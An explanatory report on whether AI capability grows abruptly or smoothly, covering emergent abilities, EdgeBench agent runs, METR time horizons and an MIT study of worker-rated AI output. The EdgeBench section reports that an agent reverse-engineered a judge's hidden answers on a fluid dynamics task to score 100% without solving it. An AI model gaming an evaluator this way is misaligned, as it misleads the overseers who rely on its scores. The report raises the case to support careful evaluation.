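Du and colleagues made a similar objection to *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), which found that a single model learns tasks gradually during training even when performance seems to jump between model sizes. They said the paper measured how probable the correct option became. Wrong options can become more probable at the same time, in which case the model isn't getting better at choosing between them.

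Du and colleagues found that scores start to improve only once the loss falls below 2.2, and they describe the climb after that as gradual. The start of improvement is hard to forecast because the flat part of the curve doesn't show where it will end, but the change isn't a leap from failure to success.

The threshold shared by the four tests may matter more for the economy than the shape of each curve. MMLU is already an average over 57 subjects. If models had started to learn those subjects at widely different losses, the average would probably have risen above chance earlier. The subjects may instead all depend on the same basic ability, which would make them a cluster. But the evidence for a cluster is weaker than four independent tests would provide, because one test is a translation of another and the two exams are much alike. The threshold loss of 2.2 also depends on the training text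 and on how the model splits it into tokens, so other developers can't use it as a warning level.

Later experiments looked for abrupt changes that no scoring rule could have produced. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random training seed. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous score that measured the largest error on any single token in the answer. Averaging over training runs can therefore mislead too. If 30% of runs learn a skill at one model size and 60% learn it at the next, the mean rises smoothly, although each run either has the skill or lacks it. A company that can afford only one large training run will get one of those two outcomes, not the average.

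*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary. These measures changed abruptly at the same time, and the paper interprets this as a real reorganisation of the model.

Two works from late 2026 treat the question as partly open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and in the losses on individual examples. It remains unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends trusting a claimed jump more if it also appears with a different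 score, a different subset of questions and a different prompt, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

Much of the evidence for real jumps comes from small models, because researchers can train them many times and inspect every stage. It is reasonable to believe that abrupt learning happens, but much less certain how often it happens in the largest models on tasks that anyone would pay for.

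### Keeping scoring and pooling apart

Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look abrupt, while averaging across tasks can smooth out sudden jumps on individual ones. Both effects can occur in the same benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark contains three tasks that follow the table above, with answers of one, five and twenty tokens. Under exact match, the model reaches 50% on them at about 2 billion, 52 billion and 830 billion parameters. Its average score on the three is 12% at 1 billion parameters, 31% at 10 billion, 55% at 100 billion and 78% at 1,000 billion. The average rises by roughly the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, even though performance on the twenty-token task seems to improve suddenly.

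If the organisers instead gave credit for each correct token, all three tasks and their average would follow the "one token right" column. The average would then rise fastest among small models and level off among large ones. So the scoring rule still affects the average, because exact match spread the three thresholds apart.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that pooling easy and hard questions in one benchmark can also create an apparent threshold. For instance, a model might gradually master the easy half before it makes any progress on the hard half. Its total score would climb to about 50%, pause, and then climb again. Someone might mistake the end of the pause for the arrival of a new ability, although progress on each half was gradual. But an average with fixed weights can't climb faster than its fastest-climbing part, so pooling alone can't turn gentle curves into a steep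 jump.

Researchers can test separately whether scoring creates jumps and whether averaging hides them. To test the scoring, they can rescore the same model answers with a different metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues did. If a jump disappears, it came from the scoring. They can also keep the original metric and plot each task separately, which shows any jumps that the average hid.

### Many small skills under one smooth loss

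The quantization model of neural scaling, a theory by Michaud and colleagues, offers an explanation for why loss follows a regular power law even if models learn skills abruptly. In this theory, skills are discrete units, or "quanta". Larger models have room for more skills, and they learn the most useful ones first.

A short calculation shows how this can produce a power law. Rank the skills by how often the text calls for them, and suppose that the skill ranked k is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), where a is positive. Suppose also that lacking any skill costs the same amount of loss each time the text needs it. A model that has learned the first n skills still pays for all the others:

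remaining loss ∝ sum of 1/k^(1+a) over all k > n ≈ 1/(a × n^a)

If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power law, 1/N^a.

With a = 1, a model with 10 skills still has 5.8% of the avoidable loss, one with 100 skills has 0.6%, and one with 1,000 has 0.06%. Learning the 11th skill removes about 0.5% of the original avoidable loss, which might show up on a graph as a small step, while learning the 101st removes about 0.006%, which is too small to see. A smaller value of a would make the decline slower but equally smooth.

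A useful task may need several skills at once, and Schaeffer and colleagues describe the idea that a larger model is more likely to have all of them. If a contract needs nine common skills and one rare one, a model might fail at it until it learns the rare one. Learning that skill would reduce the loss only slightly, because it matters so little for predicting ordinary text.

For the same reason, a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to economic effects. The loss weights each skill by how often it helps predict text, while its economic value depends on what people will pay for the work. A skill that affects one token in ten million could be the last one a model needs to do a well-paid task. Schaeffer and colleagues call the hypothesis very interesting, but leave open whether such skills cause emergent abilities.

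Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for hidden skills of this kind by splitting up the loss during training. Their method, POLCA, relies on the fact that training moves a model through a space with one dimension for each parameter. They first pick directions in that space along which the loss curves most sharply. For each example and each pair of neighbouring saved stages, they then estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along each direction:

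change due to direction b ≈ (slope of the example's loss along b) × (distance the model moved along b) + a correction for curvature

Adding up these changes over all of training gives each example a separate curve for every direction. The last step groups examples whose curves change at similar times, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

The researchers trained a 9-million-parameter model on addition and measured its loss on 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. When they grouped the tokens by their ordinary loss curves, 51% of the tokens in the best group involved carrying a digit, compared with 97% when they used POLCA. The average loss levelled off after about 1,000 steps. Grouping by the ordinary curves revealed no breakthroughs after that point, but about 36% of the POLCA groups had one.

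They also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Some of the groups corresponded to points of grammar, such as when to expect "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Other groups moved in opposite directions. Changes that made the model better at noun phrases that rename a preceding noun made it worse at similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. These gains and losses partly cancel in an average, so the average can hide both.

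However, many of these breakthroughs appear only in one component of the loss. For the Wikipedia groups, the full loss stayed smooth even within a group, because movement in other directions offset or blurred the sudden change. A user would see only the combined result, so the experiments support the idea that models learn through many small breakthroughs but don't show that each one makes a task suddenly possible. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that they studied only small models and that the method would be expensive to apply to large ones.

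### Jagged runs and a smooth average in EdgeBench

*EdgeBench*, which ByteDance's Seed research team published in July 2026, compares single-task curves with their average on much longer and more realistic work. Its 134 tasks cover science and machine learning, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, and take human experts an average of 57 hours. The team tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two from Chinese developers (GLM-5.1 and a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro). Each model made three 12-hour attempts at every task, and the whole study used about 38,000 hours of agent work.

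The horizontal axis here is working time within a run, and the vertical axis is the model's best score so far. The model stays the same throughout the run and improves its result by trying things, submitting work to a hidden judge and reading the feedback.

The curves for single tasks vary widely. Some rise steadily, while others stay flat for hours and then leap. But the average over all 134 tasks closely follows a curve that the team calls a log-sigmoid:

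S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling. A larger β makes the rise steeper. If t_mid is one hour and β is 1, the average reaches 50% of its ceiling after one hour, 75% after three and 90% after nine. With x as the share of the ceiling reached so far, the formula is a straight line in log-odds against the logarithm of time:

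ln(x / (1 − x)) = β × ln(t / t_mid)

On average across the five models, the formula accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the averaged curves (mean R² = 0.998). The fitting error fell steadily as the team averaged more tasks, from one to all 134. When they fitted the formula to only the first six and a half hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour average curve with a typical error of less than one point out of 100.

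#### A run that improved in steps

The average leaves out what happens in individual runs. In one, a GPT-5.5 agent had to use raw data from detectors in Hanford and Livingston to reproduce the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave, a ripple in space caused by two merging black holes.

| Working time | Best score by the end | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 47.1 | Built a working analysis and replaced a noisy frequency estimate |
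| 1 to 4 hours | 52.3 | Centred the analysis on the moment of the merger |
| 4 to 5 hours | 59.7 | Calibrated the model of the two black holes |
| 5 to 11.5 hours | 66.9 | Aligned the signal from the Hanford detector |
| 12 hours | 67.0 | Made small final corrections |

The agent submitted its work 224 times, but only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest gain came in the fifth hour, when its score for the motion of the black holes rose from 64 to 89. That component made up 30% of the task's score, so the rise added about seven points to the total. It adds less than 0.06 points to the average over 134 tasks, and a third of that after averaging over three runs.

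A sudden rise in a benchmark score doesn't always mean that ability has improved. While developing the benchmark, the team saw an agent treat the judge's feedback on a fluid dynamics task as a set of equations. After more than 400 submissions, it had worked out the hidden answers and scored 100% without solving the physics. The best solution based on a physical model scored 16.5%. The team revised or removed the tasks where they found such problems, but the example is a good reason to check how an agent achieved a sudden gain.

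#### When the theorem applies

The team also offers an explanation for the formula. They treat a task as a network of small pieces of credit, in which each piece that the agent has earned makes others easier to earn. A working program makes debugging possible, for example, and a proven lemma helps with later proofs. If this help is spread evenly through the network, progress depends on how much the agent has already done and how much is left:

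dx/du = β × x(1 − x), where u = ln(t / t_mid)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and it slows again at the end because there is little left to gain. The team uses the logarithm of time because it assumes each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required.

Their theorem gives conditions under which an average over many tasks approaches a single log-sigmoid. Within tasks, help must spread evenly enough and the pieces of credit must be small, at least on average across the benchmark. The tasks must also start close to their predicted curves. Across tasks, the midpoints, or the times at which agents reach half of the attainable score, must be similar, and so must the speeds, measured by β.

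The condition on midpoints is almost the opposite of what happens in the letting office. There, the average is smooth because the tasks jump at different times. In the theorem, tasks share one underlying trend, and averaging removes the irregular steps around it. If the midpoints differ, the average grows more slowly than the formula predicts:

average of x(1 − x) over tasks = x̄(1 − x̄) − variance of x across tasks

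Suppose two tasks each have a β of 4, with midpoints at one hour and nine hours. After three hours the agent has reached 99% of the ceiling on the first and 1% on the second, so the average is 50%. But the average is growing only about a twentieth as fast as it would if both tasks were at 50%. A graph of the average would show two rises with a plateau between them. With many tasks and widely spread midpoints, the average could again be smooth and S-shaped, but it wouldn't generally be an exact log-sigmoid.

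The excellent fit can't show which explanation is right. When the team compared S-shaped curves, the typical error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and 0.398 for a cumulative bell curve in the logarithm of time. The general mixture formula gives that bell curve when tasks have steep curves and widely spread thresholds. The 0.008-point difference is far too small to decide between the two explanations, and the team acknowledges that its preference rests on the proposed mechanism. The curves also can't fall, because they record the best score so far, and this makes it easier for any rising curve to fit well.

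The evidence that agents build on their earlier work is stronger. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six fresh two-hour attempts scored 36.1. The gap rules out luck from repeated attempts as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that the midpoints line up, since agents could learn from experience at very different times on different tasks.

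EdgeBench's main result is only an analogy for progress between models, because an agent that breaks through in its fifth hour could have done so on the day of its release, given enough time. EdgeBench also makes one comparison between releases, using 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same. The average gain during the first two hours rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. This figure is also an average, so it could reflect modest improvements on all 18 tasks or breakthroughs on a few.

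## Software tasks ordered by how long they take people

EdgeBench's horizontal axis was the time an agent had spent working. METR orders tasks by how long they take a person, so it can place models released years apart on the same scale. Its results are some of the main evidence for crashing waves, because AI success falls quickly as software tasks get longer.

### From timed experts to a time horizon

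METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, whom it hires to finish each task as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who reanalyse METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a usable time this way and relied on an expert's estimate.

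Next, METR runs each model six times on every task, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. Human reviewers then check suspicious runs, in case the model passed without doing the work. The version of the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analysed has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. Tasks from large families get less weight, so one common type of problem can't dominate the results.

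Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₁₀(human time)

Here a depends on the model's ability, and b is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. (METR uses logarithms to base 2, which only changes the units of b.) A 50% chance has log-odds of 0 and an 80% chance has log-odds of ln 4, or 1.39, so

log₁₀(50% horizon) = a / b

log₁₀(80% horizon) = (a − 1.39) / b

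The calculation doesn't use release dates. METR adds them only when it draws its chart, so the method doesn't force the trend to be smooth.

### The trend from 2025 to late 2026

METR published its first results in March 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. The paper suggested that agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold each year. There were signs of a doubling every three to five months from 2024 on, but these were based on only six data points.

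In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also retested 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the earlier error ranges.

The current figures come from METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year. METR's new suite includes much longer tasks than before, but the human times for most of them are estimated rather than measured.

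Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis under several assumptions about these errors, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

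ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be understating recent progress.

### How steeply success falls

METR's results for GPT-5 are enough to work out a slope. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The longer time is about 5.5 times the shorter, and log₁₀(5.5) is 0.74. The log-odds fall by 1.39 over that distance, so

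slope = −1.39 / 0.74 ≈ −1.9 log-odds for each tenfold increase in human time

The next table uses this slope to estimate GPT-5's success rate on tasks of other lengths. The last column shows the estimated rates if its 50% horizon grew tenfold, to about 23 hours, and the slope stayed the same.

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5 | Model with a horizon ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 98% |
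| 1 hour | 66% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 17% | 57% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 39% |

On tasks that take people between 4 and 16 hours, AI's success rate rises by 40 percentage points or more, and it goes from failing most of them to completing most of them. On fifteen-minute tasks, the rate rises by only 12 points, because GPT-5 could already do most of them. At the current rate of progress, this change takes about a year. Someone whose job consisted of eight-hour software tasks would see AI go from succeeding about one time in four to more than two times in three, while colleagues with shorter tasks would notice much less change. The next tenfold increase would most affect longer tasks.

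This pattern looks like a series of wide waves. For tasks of any fixed length, raising the success rate from 5% to 95% means a gain of 5.9 units of log-odds, which requires a little over three tenfold increases in the horizon. That takes about three years at the current rate, and would have taken about six when horizons doubled every seven months.

GPT-5 came out in 2025, so it matters whether newer models have the same slope. Published horizons sometimes suggest that slopes differ. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but according to tdo, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. That would make Grok 4's curve shallower than o3's.

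However, some of these differences are probably noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared separate slopes for each model with a single slope for all of them, using tasks they had not used to fit the curves. The single slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures, so it is reasonable to apply GPT-5's slope to newer models, at least on tasks like those in the older suite.

### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

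METR's curve assigns the same success rate to every task of a given length, but GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon in all six runs and another third in none. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of these tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. Repeated runs often agree simply because a task is very easy or very hard for a model. If METR's curves gave the right success rate for every task and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous, but 83% were.

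To allow for this, Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the models are the students:

log-odds of success = ability of the model − β × difficulty of the task

difficulty = f(human time) + effect of the task's family + effect of the task itself

The function f gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. The other two terms allow one two-hour task to be much harder than another. A further term accounts for agreement between runs, because an AI model can be unusually good or bad at a particular task for reasons its general ability doesn't capture.

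How long software tasks take people is a good guide for an employer to how well AI will do on a large batch of them, but a weaker guide to how well it will do on any one task.

AI's success rate on a single task also rises faster than METR's curve, because the curve averages over tasks with different thresholds. The theory section used the same one-third split to estimate, roughly, that success on a single task climbs almost three times as steeply as the average for tasks of similar length. If that average takes three years to go from 5% to 95%, a typical single task takes a little over one year.

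### A constant risk of failure

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length, known as the half-life model. Suppose that each minute of work, measured by how long it would take a person, carries the same small risk of a mistake from which the AI can't recover. Its chance of finishing the task is then

p = 2^(−t / h)

where t is the human time and h, the half-life, is the 50% horizon. Each extra half-life of work halves the chance of success. A model that finishes half of all two-hour tasks would finish a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks.

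Under this model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, well above METR's estimate of 25 minutes. METR's estimate may be too low. METR (2026) warns that its logistic curves are very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks and so tend to be too shallow, which makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

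The table shows how much this could matter. Its last row is an extreme case because it applies the largest change to both of GPT-5's horizons, and those two changes might not come from the same curve.

| Curve for GPT-5 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope between them | Time to go from 5% to 95% if horizons grow tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | −1.9 | 3.1 years |
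| Half-life model | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | −2.8 | 1.8 years |
| Largest changes to both horizons | 89 minutes | 50 minutes | −5.5 | 1.1 years |

All three rows could describe the same model, with similar 50% horizons and the same doubling time, but programmers would have almost three times as long to adapt in the first row as in the last.

The choice of curve matters even more to an employer who needs 99% reliability. Under the half-life model, GPT-5 would reach 99% on tasks that take a person about two minutes, but under METR's curve it would do so only on tasks that take about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

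However, the half-life model can't be right for individual tasks. If every minute of every task carried the same risk, all two-hour tasks would have about the same success rate, and GPT-5 would rarely have got the same result on all six runs. The risk per minute must therefore vary between tasks. This variation also makes the average curve shallower, because the long tasks that an AI model finishes mostly have an unusually low risk per minute. That could explain part of the gap between the half-life prediction and METR's 80% horizon.

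### From five hours to twelve

METR's chart seemed to show a jump in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, as quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

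This interval is too wide to show that progress jumped. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a five-hour horizon grows to about eight hours in that time, which is well inside the interval. The starting point was uncertain too. Even with the enlarged suite, METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate.

Even if both central estimates were exact, the change in what the model could do would be moderate. At GPT-5's slope, moving the time horizon from 4 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours adds 0.74 to the log-odds of success, which raises a 50% chance to 68%. The change looks larger when expressed as a time horizon because the horizon measures how far the success curve has shifted along the task-length axis.

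Small errors in a model's measured success rate produce large errors in its estimated time horizon. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks of about 12 hours each. If a model solves 12 of them instead of 10, its estimated horizon can rise by more than 60%.

METR had few long tasks to reduce this error with. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. By then the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do most of it. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in it that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Ten of the 19 therefore had mixed results, compared with about a third of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, so the longest tasks didn't flip straight from failure to success. In May, METR added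 a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The working week that Faisal reports in November is close to the top of the January range and well short of the later forecast. At the current rate of tenfold growth a year, the five hours of Opus 4.5 would become about 50 a year later, so steady progress can explain the record without a leap in February. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between.

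### Where difficulty hardly rises with length

On one part of METR's scale, a horizon can jump without much new ability. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to estimate how difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, instead of assuming a straight line. They found that the curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

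Suppose difficulty rises at only a quarter of its usual rate in this range. A gain in ability that normally doubles a model's time horizon would then double it four times, from 2 minutes to 32. On METR's chart, that would look like nearly four times as much progress as the same gain elsewhere.

The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-back tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures. For most individual models the improvement was too small to separate from noise, but the pooled evidence favours the flexible curve. For the strongest models, the methods gave almost the same curves.

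The flat stretch is also evidence against the half-life model. Under that model, an AI with a half-life of 10 minutes should succeed on 87% of 2-minute tasks but only 12.5% of 30-minute tasks. But if tasks of those two lengths are about equally hard on average, the AI's success rates should be similar.

Even though ability doesn't jump here, workers could still see AI become able to do many tasks at about the same time. Tasks of 5 minutes and 25 minutes have similar average thresholds, so they cluster like the scanned documents in the theory section, and a modest gain in ability can make many of them feasible together. Difficulty varies widely among tasks of the same length, which weakens this effect.

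Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. The rescaled abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at software tasks than of the length of task a model can do. Its smooth trend is good evidence that this ability grows steadily, but the number of tasks models can do may grow much less evenly.

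### Work that takes weeks or months

The METR data that Nguyen and Fithian used stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. It could level off again or rise more steeply.

Cotra gives a reason to expect it to level off. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split between several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split, and teams nearly always divide work that would take one person years. Many long projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks or less. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on software projects of any size, with some agents planning the work and others carrying it out. A modest gain in ability would then bring a very wide range of projects within reach at once.

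Cotra doubts that dividing long projects into smaller tasks will fully work. People on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and much of that understanding is never written down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap to run and can do tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger, so the time horizon is a weak guide to when AI will be able to complete projects that take months.

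A long horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't guarantee a long one in ordinary software work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. In the November update, METR added a new task that required judgment, and no model's work on it was good enough for METR to use. Faisal also reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate horizons on real work. At 80% success, they were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

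If real work simply lagged behind METR's tasks by a fixed factor, the same waves would arrive later. But the waves depend on human time predicting difficulty well, and outside software it can be a weak predictor. METR found a low correlation between the two on tasks that involved understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found little connection across a broad range of paid work.

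## Workers' judgments of AI output on thousands of tasks

METR's steep curves come from software and research tasks, which are a small part of paid work. The MIT study that named crashing waves and rising tides covers far more occupations. In it, Mertens and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI answers to thousands of tasks from their own occupations. AI did only about ten percentage points worse on tasks that take a working week than on tasks that take an hour. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI progress is mostly a rising tide, but that conclusion also depends on how success on single tasks changes from one model to the next, which the survey didn't measure.

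### From an occupation to a score

The researchers started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 that GPT-4 estimated a language model could speed up by at least 10%. For each task, GPT-5 then wrote six instances, which are specific scenarios of up to about 150 words. It checked that each instance covered a meaningful part of the task, needed only text as output, and contained all the necessary information. It rewrote instances that failed, up to ten times. The researchers dropped the 232 tasks that still had too few valid instances.

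In one five-minute instance, a restaurant's till has broken, and the waiter must split a table's bill three ways, with half-price appetisers and different taxes on food and alcohol. In a four-hour instance, the task is to prepare a slide presentation about a late software project. In a one-week instance, the task is to design a nine-month programme to train future managers at a manufacturing firm.

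The study used 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and five of them answered each instance. All 41 models got the same prompt, which limited answers to 700 words. The limit probably made little difference in most cases, because 84% of answers were shorter than 600 words.

The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Raters had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation they were rating. Each rater picked a task from a list for that occupation, confirmed that the specific instance of the task was realistic and representative, and scored five answers without knowing that AI had written them. Raters also estimated how long the task would take a person.

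| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful, needs substantial or complete rework |
| 4–6 | Useful after edits |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's output |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's output |

The main results count a score of 7 or more as a success.

The researchers excluded people who failed more than one of four attention checks, gave nearly the same score to everything, contradicted themselves or rushed through the pages. In total, they discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected. The final dataset has 60,845 ratings covering 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks. The median task takes a person 2.75 hours, and about 80% take between half an hour and 25 hours.

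### A shallow curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR, but they used a single curve for all 41 models:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(human time in minutes)

They fitted similar curves for the two stricter quality levels. The table gives the success rates that these curves imply, with the overall averages in the last row.

| Time the task takes a person | At least sufficient (7+) | At least average (8+) | Superior (9) |
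|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |
| All tasks | 60% | 49.7% | 27% |

On METR's tasks, by comparison, GPT-5's estimated success rate falls from 86% at 15 minutes to 9% at 40 hours.

The researchers sorted tasks into 22 job families, such as management or healthcare support. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair (where the survey covers only the tasks that involve text). In 11 families, success fell significantly as tasks got longer, with slopes between −0.14 and −0.39. In the other 11, the researchers couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. Some of those estimates are rough. The slope for legal work, for example, is +0.07, but it comes from only 600 ratings, and the true value could easily be −0.3 or +0.4.

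Models released in 2025 beat older ones on tasks of every length, by about 8 points on five-minute tasks and 9 points on 40-hour tasks, so the curve moved up with almost no change in slope. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by about 10 points on five-minute tasks but by only 6 points on 40-hour tasks, so their curve is steeper. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine shorter ones, which size alone doesn't provide.

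To measure the speed of progress, they kept only the best models of each quarter and added release dates:

log-odds of success = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀(minutes) + 0.411 × (years since January 2023)

On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of different lengths, it rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year.

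If this trend continues, the best models will produce work of sufficient quality on 88–97% of attempts by 2030, depending on task length. The projected ranges are 85–96% for average quality and 78–91% for superior quality. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so ratings of newer models could test the trend. For tasks of an hour and a half, the equation predicts about 81% at the end of 2026.

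Mertens and colleagues call these projections an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling and algorithmic progress may slow. But progress has sped up on METR's software tasks. If it has also sped up in other kinds of work, the projections for 2030 are too low.

Mertens and colleagues have already revised their figures once. In the April version, they had 17,205 ratings, which over-represented white-collar occupations, and had discarded 34.6% of their data. They reported a slope of −0.31 and projected success rates of 80–95% by 2029. The steepest job family, personal care and service, had a slope of −0.93 based on 485 ratings. In the larger version, published on 21 July 2026, its slope was −0.39 based on 1,770 ratings. The overall curve is fairly stable, but the estimates for small fields are much less so.

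### Why a flat curve gives a short doubling time

The July version reports that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Comparing this with METR's current doubling time of about 3.6 months is misleading because a flatter curve produces a shorter doubling time.

When success improves, the curve moves up. To find the new time horizon, we have to move right along the curve until success has fallen back to the old rate. On a flat curve, that point is a long way to the right. As a formula:

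doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) × (steepness of the curve) / (yearly gain in log-odds)

A slope of 0.308 and a yearly gain of 0.411 give 2.7 months. The next table changes only the slope.

| Slope | Success after one year on tasks now at 60% | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 69% | 17.6 months |
| −0.308 | 69% | 2.7 months |
| −0.03 | 69% | 8 days |

AI improves at the same rate in all three rows, and a worker would see the same improvement in its output. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by the yearly change in success rates. But they also use the doubling time to place their results at the fast end of existing estimates.

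The doubling time fell from 3.8 months in the April version of the study to 2.7 months in the July version, although the estimated gain changed little. It was 8 to 11 points a year in April and 7.9 to 10 in July.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the time-horizon method to other benchmarks and includes a rule for when not to use it. METR considers the link between task length and success too weak for a time horizon to mean much if, for more than half the models, the log-odds of success fall by less than 0.25 each time task length doubles. In the MIT data, the log-odds fall by only about 0.08 per doubling.

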